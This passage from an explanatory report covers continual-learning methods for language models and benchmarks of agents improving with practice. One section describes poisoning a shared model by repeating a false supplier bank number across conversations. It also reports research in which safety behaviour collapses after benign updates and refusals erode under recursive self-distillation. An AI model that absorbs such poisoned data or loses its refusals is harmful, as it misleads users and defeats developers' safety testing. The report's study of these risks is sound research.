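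Their own remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to ordinary training that gives new starting weights to a small fraction of the network's least-used units after each example. Networks trained this way appeared to keep their plasticity indefinitely. The group published a fuller account in 2024. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives evidence that purely linear networks don't lose plasticity. Such networks are too simple for language, but the finding suggests that the nonlinear steps that make networks powerful also contribute to the loss of plasticity.

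### Updating a few memory slots

In the invoice model, the safest weight to change for client B was b, because nothing else used it. Sparse memory finetuning is a method for finding such weights in a real language model. Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer in a model of about 1.3 billion parameters with a memory of a million slots. Each slot holds 1,024 trainable numbers, and the model reads only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token.

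The training signal is ordinary next-token prediction on sentences that state the new fact. Updating every slot that these sentences use would still cause forgetting, because some slots do general work such as predicting grammar. The method therefore gives each slot i a score:

score(i) = (share of current reads that go to slot i) × ln[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)].

Here N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. Suppose a grammar slot gets 0.5% of the current reads, but 999 of the 1,000 ordinary batches use it too. Its score is 0.005 × ln(1,001/1,000), or about 0.000005. A slot that gets 0.2% of the reads but is used by only nine ordinary batches scores 0.002 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.009. For single facts, the method updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything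 else. Some facts need far fewer slots. For example, the model could learn that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* is named Vienna from updates to 25 slots.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on other questions. Its score fell by 11% with their method, compared with 89% with full finetuning, which updates every weight, and 71% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

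These tests covered only factual knowledge, which a product could also keep in a searchable file. Lin and colleagues hope agents will eventually improve at coding this way, but leave that to future work. The method also needs a model with memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) showed that these layers can be added to an existing model with half a billion parameters.

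The same four researchers then compared finetuning methods on medical exam questions in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The sparse method raised the exam score by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original model's. LoRA and full finetuning raised the exam score more but caused more forgetting. The sparse method was therefore more stable in this test, but partly because it was less plastic.

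### Training a model to match its better-informed self

Self-distillation takes what a model would write with some extra text, such as the manager's correction, in its context window, and trains the model to write the same thing without that text. This moves what the model gained through in-context learning into its weights.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used this method to learn from expert demonstrations. A copy of the model that sees a demonstration, c, acts as the teacher. The student sees only the task, x, and writes an answer, y. Training then adjusts the student's weights, θ, to reduce

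D = average of ln[π_θ(y | x) / π(y | x, c)],

which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If D reaches zero, the student behaves as if it had seen the demonstration. (In practice, a variant that swaps the roles of the two distributions worked better.)

Ordinary finetuning trains the model to copy the expert's text, which may be quite unlike what the model would write, so the weights have to change more than in self-distillation. Self-distillation uses answers the student has written, and the teacher corrects them in a style close to the student's. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured forgetting by the average score on six older tests, which was 65.5% before training.

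| New task | New-task score before | After ordinary finetuning | After self-distillation | Older tests after ordinary finetuning | Older tests after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more and forgot much less on all three tasks. When the researchers taught one model the three tasks in sequence, it kept each skill while learning the next.

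They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its pretraining. It answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary finetuning. A model that received the right article with each question scored 91%. Changing the weights was therefore no more accurate than a perfect search, but it doesn't depend on a search finding the right article.

Self-distillation takes about four times as long as ordinary finetuning, and it depends on how well the model learns in context. On the science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary finetuning, but the 7-billion-parameter model did four points better and a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Scale makes lasting learning easier in this respect. Self-distillation worked poorly for deeper changes, such as teaching a model to reason at length.

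A related method trains a model on feedback about its own attempts instead of on demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced it as a way to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested that claim by training models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. After the first stage, self-distillation reached 56.4% in mathematics, against 44.7% for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares groups of attempts. By the end, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the 48.9% the model had scored before this training. The models trained with GRPO finished above their starting scores in every category.

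Self-distillation corrects every token, so it repeats the teacher's mistakes and quirks many times within one answer. If the teacher's weights also follow the student's, the next round of corrections repeats them again. One version with this kind of teacher collapsed in the third stage, and its score stayed near zero. In *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026), a model whose teacher updated on a fixed schedule fell from 74% to zero within a few training steps. Updating the teacher only when the student had made solid progress prevented a collapse throughout the 300-step experiment.

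Wang and colleagues tested a different form of self-distillation on a longer sequence of tasks, so their results don't contradict those of Shenfeld and colleagues. But they show that training on a model's own answers isn't enough to prevent forgetting. GRPO was more reliable here, but it needs a reward that a program can calculate, and much everyday work doesn't provide one.

### Letting the model write its own lessons

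Training a model on raw text can teach it little of what the text says. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a passage, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model got 33.5% right, only slightly more than the 32.7% it scored without the training.

A system called SEAL has a language model rewrite new material as its own training data. The model reads a passage, lists some of its implications, and is then trained on the list using LoRA. A program tests the updated model on questions about the passage, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the lists that led to the best scores. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy without seeing the passage reached 47.0%, slightly better than the 46.3% from training on lists by GPT-4.1, a much more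 powerful model.

SEAL has no mechanism for keeping old knowledge. When Zweiger and colleagues had it learn a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. The system is also slow, because judging each list requires training and testing a separate version of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages, five lists per passage and three trials of each list needs 750 such runs and takes about six hours on two high-end chips. Every passage must also come with test questions, which rarely accompany the new information an agent receives at work.

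### Training on the text being read

Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is reading. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, wanted a model to handle long texts without looking back at every earlier token. Their model can look back only about 8,000 tokens. It compresses older text into its weights by predicting each token and learning from the errors. After each batch of about a thousand tokens, it makes the update

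Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the prediction error on batch i),

where η is the step size. Only certain layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each of those has a fixed partner that protects knowledge from pretraining.

Such updates help a conventionally pretrained model little, because its starting weights were optimized to predict text without further updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore included the updates in pretraining and optimized the starting weights to predict well after updating. With a 128,000-token context, their 3-billion-parameter model predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer and processed it 2.7 times as fast.

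Its memory for details was poor. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, the standard model retrieved it 99% of the time and theirs 6%. Tandon and colleagues compare this kind of memory to that of a student who has forgotten the first word of their first lecture but still benefits from its ideas. Training was also 3.4 times slower on short texts, which make up most of pretraining.

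The model's weights change during use, but they return to their starting values for each new document. This doesn't solve the invoice problem, because Monday's correction would still be missing on Friday. Keeping the updates would bring back the danger of forgetting, which the reset avoids.

### Is forgetting curable?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and co-author of the work on continual backpropagation, has founded a company called Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

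The results that Dohare and colleagues reported in 2023 concern loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn. They show that refreshing little-used units preserves this ability, but not that the network keeps what it has already learned. Refreshing a unit could even cause forgetting if the unit is idle only because its knowledge is rarely needed, such as the tax rules for a client who orders once a year.

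The two problems are still plausibly connected. New learning does the most damage when it has to change weights that old abilities depend on. A supply of fresh units could let the model store new learning elsewhere, as b could have done in the invoice model.

Sparse memory and self-distillation provide better evidence that forgetting is treatable, since both removed most of it in some experiments. But those experiments covered a thousand facts or three skills, and some forgetting remained. Wang and colleagues observed a collapse over four tasks, so success on a short sequence may not continue over years of work.

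### Obstacles outside the laboratory

A method that never forgot anything would still need reliable feedback to learn from. A manager who replies "Shorter, please" to a draft email may want every email shorter, or only those to this client, or only this one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one reply can imply several changes for different situations, or give no sound basis for any lasting change. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) nevertheless proposes training directly on users' follow-up messages, partly to adapt models to individual users. Feedback can also arrive late. A company may not find out for weeks whether a payment reminder worked, and it may have sent three more by then.

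The developer usually trains the model on its own servers and can't enter a customer's systems to see what really happened. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that works without this access. The model extracts general lessons from records of its past work, and the developer trains them into the weights. The improved model then goes back into use and produces more records.

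Training on records nobody can check makes deliberate deception easier. Suppose a fraudster tells a model in thousands of conversations that a well-known supplier has a new bank account number. If the model's weights are fixed and it stores no notes, each lie affects only the conversation it appears in. But if the developer trains a shared model on those conversations, the model may start giving the false number to other companies.

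Giving each customer separate weights would contain the damage, but full copies would be very expensive. At two bytes per weight, one copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and a million copies would take up 810 petabytes. They would also be slow to run, because chips work most efficiently when they process many customers' requests with the same weights.

Small additions to a model's weights take much less memory than a full copy. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA addition might have 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many as the matrix. A customer whose corrections changed 500 memory slots of 1,024 numbers each would need only about one megabyte. So serving a full copy for every customer would cost too much, but some personal learning is probably affordable.

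Separate versions make safety testing harder, because the tests cover only the model before its updates. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) demonstrates the problem with a model deliberately made fragile. The model behaved safely in tests, but its safety scores dropped sharply after a single update on harmless data and stayed low after hundreds more. This proves that passing a test can't guarantee safety after an update, but it doesn't show that ordinary models are this fragile.

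*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including safety and factual accuracy, as models adapted to new tasks. Ordinary finetuning changed them the most. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also changed them, but much less.

Repeated self-distillation can also make a model less safe when the feedback looks harmless. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that models which had refused dangerous requests became more willing to answer them over successive rounds. Their scores in mathematics and instruction-following held up, so a developer who checked only for lost skills would have missed the change. The main experiments trained on dangerous requests, and training on randomly chosen harmless ones didn't have this effect.

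Testing after every update would catch more of these failures. But according to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), standard methods for aligning a model with human preferences assume a single pass, and repeating the whole process for each small correction is impractical.

### Retraining as a substitute

As recently as April 2026, Goyal and colleagues described language models as typically static after training. The memory features that OpenAI released that year for ChatGPT and Codex store what they learn as text. Meta has published its sparse memory method as research, using a model hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

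Developers can also use experience from one model to train the next. This periodic retraining avoids many of the problems of updating a model while it is in use. Developers have time to filter out false data and mix in old examples to limit forgetting. They can then run full safety tests before release, and all users still share one set of weights.

Periodic retraining is a good answer to the claim that experience can never change a model's weights. If thousands of users correct the same programming mistake, the next version may stop making it. The loop in *Online Experiential Learning* could also run more often. If new versions came every few days instead of every few months, the practical difference from continuous learning would be smaller.

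Tandon and colleagues observe that even a chatbot retrained every hour would be the same for every user at any given moment, whereas each person's brain learns from that person's own life. Suppose a company replaces its clerk every six months with someone who has studied the records of thousands of clerks. Each new clerk will be better at handling invoices in general, but may know nothing about a particular client's order numbers. The developer may also have good reasons to leave such details out of the training data, since they are private and of no use to anyone else.

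For general skills, then, periodic retraining largely answers the objection that language models can't learn. It helps much less with knowledge that only one customer needs, which has to come from notes or customer-specific weights. It doesn't help an agent that needs to learn something during a long task, before the next version is released.

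## Do current systems improve with practice?

Current AI systems improve with practice on some tasks, but unevenly, and experience sometimes makes them worse. A high score alone doesn't show that a system improved, because a capable model may do well on its first attempt and learn nothing afterwards.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) does not settle whether current systems improve with practice. The exam has 120 jobs from 89 professional roles. Each job has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass them in order. The best system, Anthropic's coding product Claude Code running the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of all levels. It may have learned from earlier levels, or it may have known most of what it needed before it started. When the examiners explained what was wrong with a failed submission and allowed one revision, the median system passed 5.3 percentage points more levels,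 but a second attempt can help even an agent that remembers nothing afterwards.

### Separating learning from ability

To isolate learning, researchers run the same system twice on the same tasks. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts each task afresh. The difference between the two scores is the gain. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide this by the largest gain the system could have made:

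normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Suppose an agent scores 0.40 out of 1 when it starts each invoice afresh and 0.55 when it keeps its experience. It has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. Dividing by the possible improvement keeps the measure fair to strong systems, which have less room to improve. An agent that goes from 0.90 to 0.95 has a normalised gain of 50%, although its score rises by only 0.05.

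Asawa and colleagues built 301 problems in six series, on software repair, radio monitoring, disease studies, databases, poker and sales forecasting. The problems in each series share a pattern that a system can't know in advance but can discover as it works. In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored in tables with cryptic names. It has to find out for itself that prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else.

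The agent can make up to 15 trial queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if it took fewer queries. An agent that remembers which column marks verified purchases can count those purchases with one query and score 14/15, or about 0.93. An agent that first has to find the right table and column might need four queries, and would score 0.73. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

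On this series, Claude Code running the Sonnet 4.6 model averaged about 0.21 per question when it started afresh and 0.55 when it kept its history, a normalised gain of 43.6%. Across all six series, no system averaged more than 25.4%. The averages depended on both the model and the way it kept its experience:

| How the system keeps its experience | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
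|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding product that compacts its history | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notes that the model updates as it works | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which stores memories and retrieves the most relevant | Not tested | 20.2% |
| Agentic context engineering, a growing list of lessons | Not tested | 8.6% |

Keeping the full history did better than most of the dedicated memory systems. The list of lessons, which Zhang and colleagues devised to keep an agent from erasing all its notes at once, gained less than half as much as the full history did with the same model, and cost more than three times as much to run.

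Mem0, the exception, matched the full history in the original results and leads it by 22.4% to 18.9% in the revised figures on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. The original margins of error were wider than that difference, so the two methods may be equally good. The revision also lowered the best gain to 24.1%. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, none with a model newer than April's Claude Opus 4.7, so a gain of about a quarter describes the models of early 2026. The organisers were still working on a human baseline, so nobody yet knows how much a person would gain.

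Experience helped most on tasks where remembering data was nearly enough to do well. In the sales series, an agent sees one shop's figures for one year at a time, so saving the earlier figures gives it far more to work with. Claude Code's gain there was 65.1%. Most systems gained little in poker, where they had to work out how an opponent plays, or in the disease studies, where they had to combine evidence from differently biased groups of patients. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept notes.

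Asawa and colleagues report that agents often clung to early conclusions after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, but they also overreacted to recent results. One agent forecast flat sales for a bed frame in New York. When its overall score then slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it responded by forecasting growth of about 16% a year for the same bed frame.

### Long runs of ordinary work

Every series of tasks in that benchmark contains something worth learning, but ordinary work may not. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran two existing tests without clearing the agent's history and files between tasks. Their agents did up to 20 tasks in a row as a personal assistant on a simulated phone, or up to 40 repairs in a row to one software project. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as when they started each task afresh, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did 5.9 percentage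 points worse.

All three models produced 20 to 60% fewer tokens per task. On the software projects they opened fewer files, since they already knew the code. But the agents also reused scripts that contained mistakes. One agent wrote a script that fetched a phone's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on the disk and was reused in later tasks, although it would miss any contacts after the 130th. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs that used scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything.

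Keeping more of the history made the results worse. When Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, all three models scored lower on the software projects than they did with a fresh start, DeepSeek by 15.1 points. This seems to contradict *Continual Learning Bench*, where keeping the full history worked best. The difference may be due to how relevant the history was. The problems in Asawa and colleagues' benchmark are closely related by design, whereas the software sessions grew to as many as 900,000 tokens, much of which probably had no bearing on the next repair.

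*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of memory on sequences of coding, research and language tasks. Some sequences were built so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while others offered no such guarantee. The memory designs differed much more clearly on the reusable sequences. On the other sequences, and on separate tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made results worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, whose tasks also build on one another, found that working through them in order generally helps, though how much varies widely with the model and the subject.

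Practice also saves newer models effort more reliably than it improves their results. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on series of related machine-learning problems, allowing 30 minutes for most problems. One agent ran Claude Opus 5 and another ran GPT-5.6 Sol, both from the summer of 2026. After a quarter of the allotted time, agents that had kept their experience led those starting fresh by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still doing better with experience than without it.

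Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so a difference of a point or two could be chance. The early lead is better supported, because it appeared for all five agents. Agents with experience didn't have to rediscover what worked, but a fresh agent usually caught up within half an hour. The head start is still worth money to an employer who pays by the minute.

### Practising a board game

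The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents get better at a game with practice, as people do. It chose the card-based board game Earthborne Rangers because the game is too obscure for models to have learned much about it in training. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes a test in which models played a board game 10 or 30 times. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. The paper reported almost no improvement, even over 30 games.

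The agents' main weakness was tactical. In this game, setbacks remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while someone playing at random loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight rounds, and they didn't get better at avoiding these losses.

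The agents also experimented too little. Before each game, a player builds a deck of one of 32 basic types, some perhaps twice as powerful as others. Every model used the same type in at least half of its practice games. Advice from an experienced player raised the models' scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out a good strategy as well as finding one. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

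Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes a measure of learning that Epoch added in late July. An agent plays eight practice games and then two that count, and Epoch takes the better score of those two. Epoch then subtracts the agent's score from a separate run, in which it gets only two games and must do its best immediately. If the agent reaches 14 objectives after practice and 9 without it, its learning score is 5.

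At the end of July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch had meanwhile clarified its instructions to the agents and halved the number of runs in its larger experiments, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. But Epoch observed that newer models took better notes, which is a plausible cause.

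Epoch also recruited 15 people, with varying experience of the game, to play under conditions as close to the agents' as possible. Two dropped out early, and the best of the other 13 achieved all 21 objectives. Since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, leading models have scored higher on average than the median person and have occasionally matched the best person.

Comparing how much people and models learned is harder. Epoch can't erase people's memory of the practice games, so it compares their last two games with their first two. The players knew that the first games wouldn't count, which could make their improvement look larger than it was, but Epoch reviewed the game records and found no sign that they had played those games carelessly.

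Astra succeeded partly because of a single card that let it avoid much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player had relied on the card too. Epoch banned the card in September because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick. The ban makes the scores a better measure of all-round play, but it also removes a discovery that a good learner might make. In tests on several other models, the ban hardly affected scores.

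In July Epoch also paid an outside firm, Generality Labs, to audit the benchmark. The auditors praised the game but thought that the setup prevented models from learning as much as they could. Agents could learn only through their notes and the summaries from compaction, and their notes filled up with anecdotes and contradictions. The auditors recommended several changes, most of which Epoch rejected:

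- **Comparison runs without notes or compaction.** Epoch considers the learning score a partial answer, since an agent with only two games takes far fewer notes.
- **Regular reorganisation of the notes, and warnings before each compaction.** Epoch declined, because it wants to measure how well models manage these things by themselves.
- **Many more games.** Epoch tried 18 games instead of 10, but the extra games added cost and made little difference.
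- **The same compaction method for every model.** Epoch found this persuasive but kept each company's own method, because that is what customers are likely to use.

Epoch accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models can learn, and its own results support the auditors' concern. Changing how much text a model could accumulate before compaction altered some models' scores by one to three objectives, about as much as most leading models gained from practice.

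### Games without instructions

Scores have risen much faster on ARC-AGI-3, the games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The first level is easy enough for players to work out the basic idea, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

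The test has no comparison run without experience, but it hardly needs one. Random play almost never gets past the first level, so a player has to find out something about the game to make progress.

The test scores each level by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the player's, then squaring the result, with a cap for very efficient play. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. People seeing the games for the first time could solve all of them. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

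Astra scored 99.9% in September in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The harness with OpenAI's features also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and compacts it when it grows too long.

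In a separate run with OpenAI's features, Astra scored 98.6% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. On average, it used about half as many actions per level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

Newer models have since reached or approached the maximum with their providers' features, but not without them:

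| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not tested |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* gives the higher November figures and also lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The lower figures are from two November newsletters by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

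Many other recent models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored only 2.6% on it, despite scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that don't change while someone solves them. A model can evidently be good at working out a rule from examples without being good at finding one by trial and error.

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the 37-point difference comes from what the software kept between moves. The 99.9% score is the better guide to what a customer's agent can do, since customers can use the same features. The 62.7% score measures how well the model does when it has to decide what will matter later, as an agent must when it writes notes for future use.

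A harness can also give a model too much help. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the games and then tried them on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another, so such a score mostly measures the researchers' work. OpenAI's features, by contrast, manage long conversations in general and don't supply strategies for particular games.

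ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike much real work, the games have a narrow format and a clear end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Why the results differ

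A model that beats most people at discovering the rules of a new game doesn't improve quickly at everything else, partly because the tests require knowledge to last for very different lengths of time. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person only a few minutes, and a model never needs what it learned in one game for the next. In Earthborne Rangers, a model has to remember a lesson from the first game until the tenth, even though it compacts its history several times in each game.

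The kind of knowledge matters too. A rule such as "this key rotates the blue bar" is either right or wrong, and a system can test it with its next move. Astra wrote such rules down in its own compact notation. ARC Prize noticed that once leading models understand how a game works, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do.

Strategy is harder to learn this way. "Deal with threats before pursuing objectives" is easy to write in a note, but following it requires judging every round which threats are worth the cards. The feedback is also less informative, because the final score of a long game reflects hundreds of decisions and doesn't show which were bad.

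A harness can hide a model's learning or support it, depending on what it preserves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. The Decoder attributes this to the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and reports that the score rose dramatically when OpenAI's software kept the reasoning. The model may have worked out a rule on one move and had to work it out again on the next. Yet Froger and colleagues' agents did worse when they kept more of their history, so the best harness for a short game may work poorly for a month of office work.

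Training on similar games could also raise the scores. A company can generate thousands of puzzles that look like a benchmark, have a model solve them, and train on the successful solutions. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning record in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the colours in the puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name.

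ARC Prize made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to reduce this problem. A model that had practised on many invented games would still have to discover the rules of each new one, but it would know what kinds of rules to look for. Epoch thinks focused training would probably improve scores on Earthborne Rangers too, and that AI companies haven't made it a priority. If so, models may learn quickly only in the kinds of situation their developers prepared them for, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores would overstate how fast models could learn an unfamiliar job.

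Most jobs require both kinds of learning. An agent that handles invoices can learn which clients want an order number and include it every time, if its software saves that information. Learning how hard to press a client who pays late is more like learning the board game, and the evidence that agents improve at such skills is recent and modest.

### Learning with fixed weights

None of these results comes from a system that changes its weights as it gains experience. Every improvement came from notes, files or other text, and would disappear if that text were deleted. Asawa and colleagues would like to add weight-updating methods to their benchmark but had not tested any when they published. Neither the modest gains nor Astra's success is therefore evidence about how well methods such as sparse memory finetuning or self-distillation work.

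Froger and colleagues changed a model's weights to make it better at learning from experience, but they made the changes before the test. They used reinforcement learning to train Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on tasks that followed a long earlier session. The reward for each task also depended on how well later tasks went, so training rewarded the model for leaving useful files and conclusions behind.

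They then tested it on long sessions of software repair, although its training had involved only personal-assistant tasks. Experience still hurt its performance on balance, and it scored 6.0 percentage points lower than when it started each repair afresh. After ordinary training on separate tasks, the same model had scored 21.9 points lower. The new training also made it more careful, and it ran tests about 2.7 times per repair instead of 1.1.

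## What does more scale buy, and what could stop it?

More computing power makes language models better at predicting text, at a rate researchers can forecast fairly well. It has also helped them reason and act better, though mostly in combination with new training methods. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for lasting learning. The growth in computing power may slow within a few years, because the leading developers' use of chips has been growing faster than the supply.

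### Three kinds of scaling

People use "scaling" for three ways of spending computing power on a language model.

- **Larger pretraining runs** train a model with more weights on more text. The developer pays for this once.
- **More reinforcement learning** has the model make more attempts at tasks and learn from the scores. The developer pays for this once too.
- **More computation while answering** lets a finished model write longer reasoning or make several attempts. Someone pays for this every time the model answers.

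A forecast can be right about one kind of scaling and wrong about another. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls headlines from late 2024 that declared scaling dead because larger pretraining runs reportedly no longer produced worthwhile gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to confirm this. GPT-5 came out six months later and was much better, although OpenAI used less computing power to train it than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Progress from pretraining had stalled for a while, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were still improving models.

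Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many tests on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5 scores 150. The first reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

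### How prediction improves with size

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the models' losses. (The loss is the average of the penalty −ln p over all tokens.) Researchers call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team built:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

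Chinchilla itself had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

L = 1.690 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times more of each, the result is

L = 1.690 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

The computing power needed for training grows roughly with N × D, so the second model needs a hundred times as much. The increase removes about half of the loss above the minimum. The drop of 0.12 applies to every token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model would typically give the true text a probability about 200,000 times as high as the smaller model would.

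More weights can't fully make up for a shortage of text. If the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens and the model grows without limit, the second term disappears, but the loss falls only to 1.85. Increasing both the model and the data tenfold gives a lower loss.

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the Chinchilla paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. With their corrected constants, the minimum loss is 1.82 instead of 1.69, and the losses for the two models above are about 1.97 and 1.89. The loss still falls smoothly, but the same hundredfold increase reduces it by less. Both sets of constants describe the model designs and data of 2022, so they illustrate how scaling works but can't predict the loss of a current model.

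### From lower loss to new abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a given fall in it could come from better grammar, better arithmetic or both. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing but large ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

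Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets credit only if all five are right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. In one large collection of tests, Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

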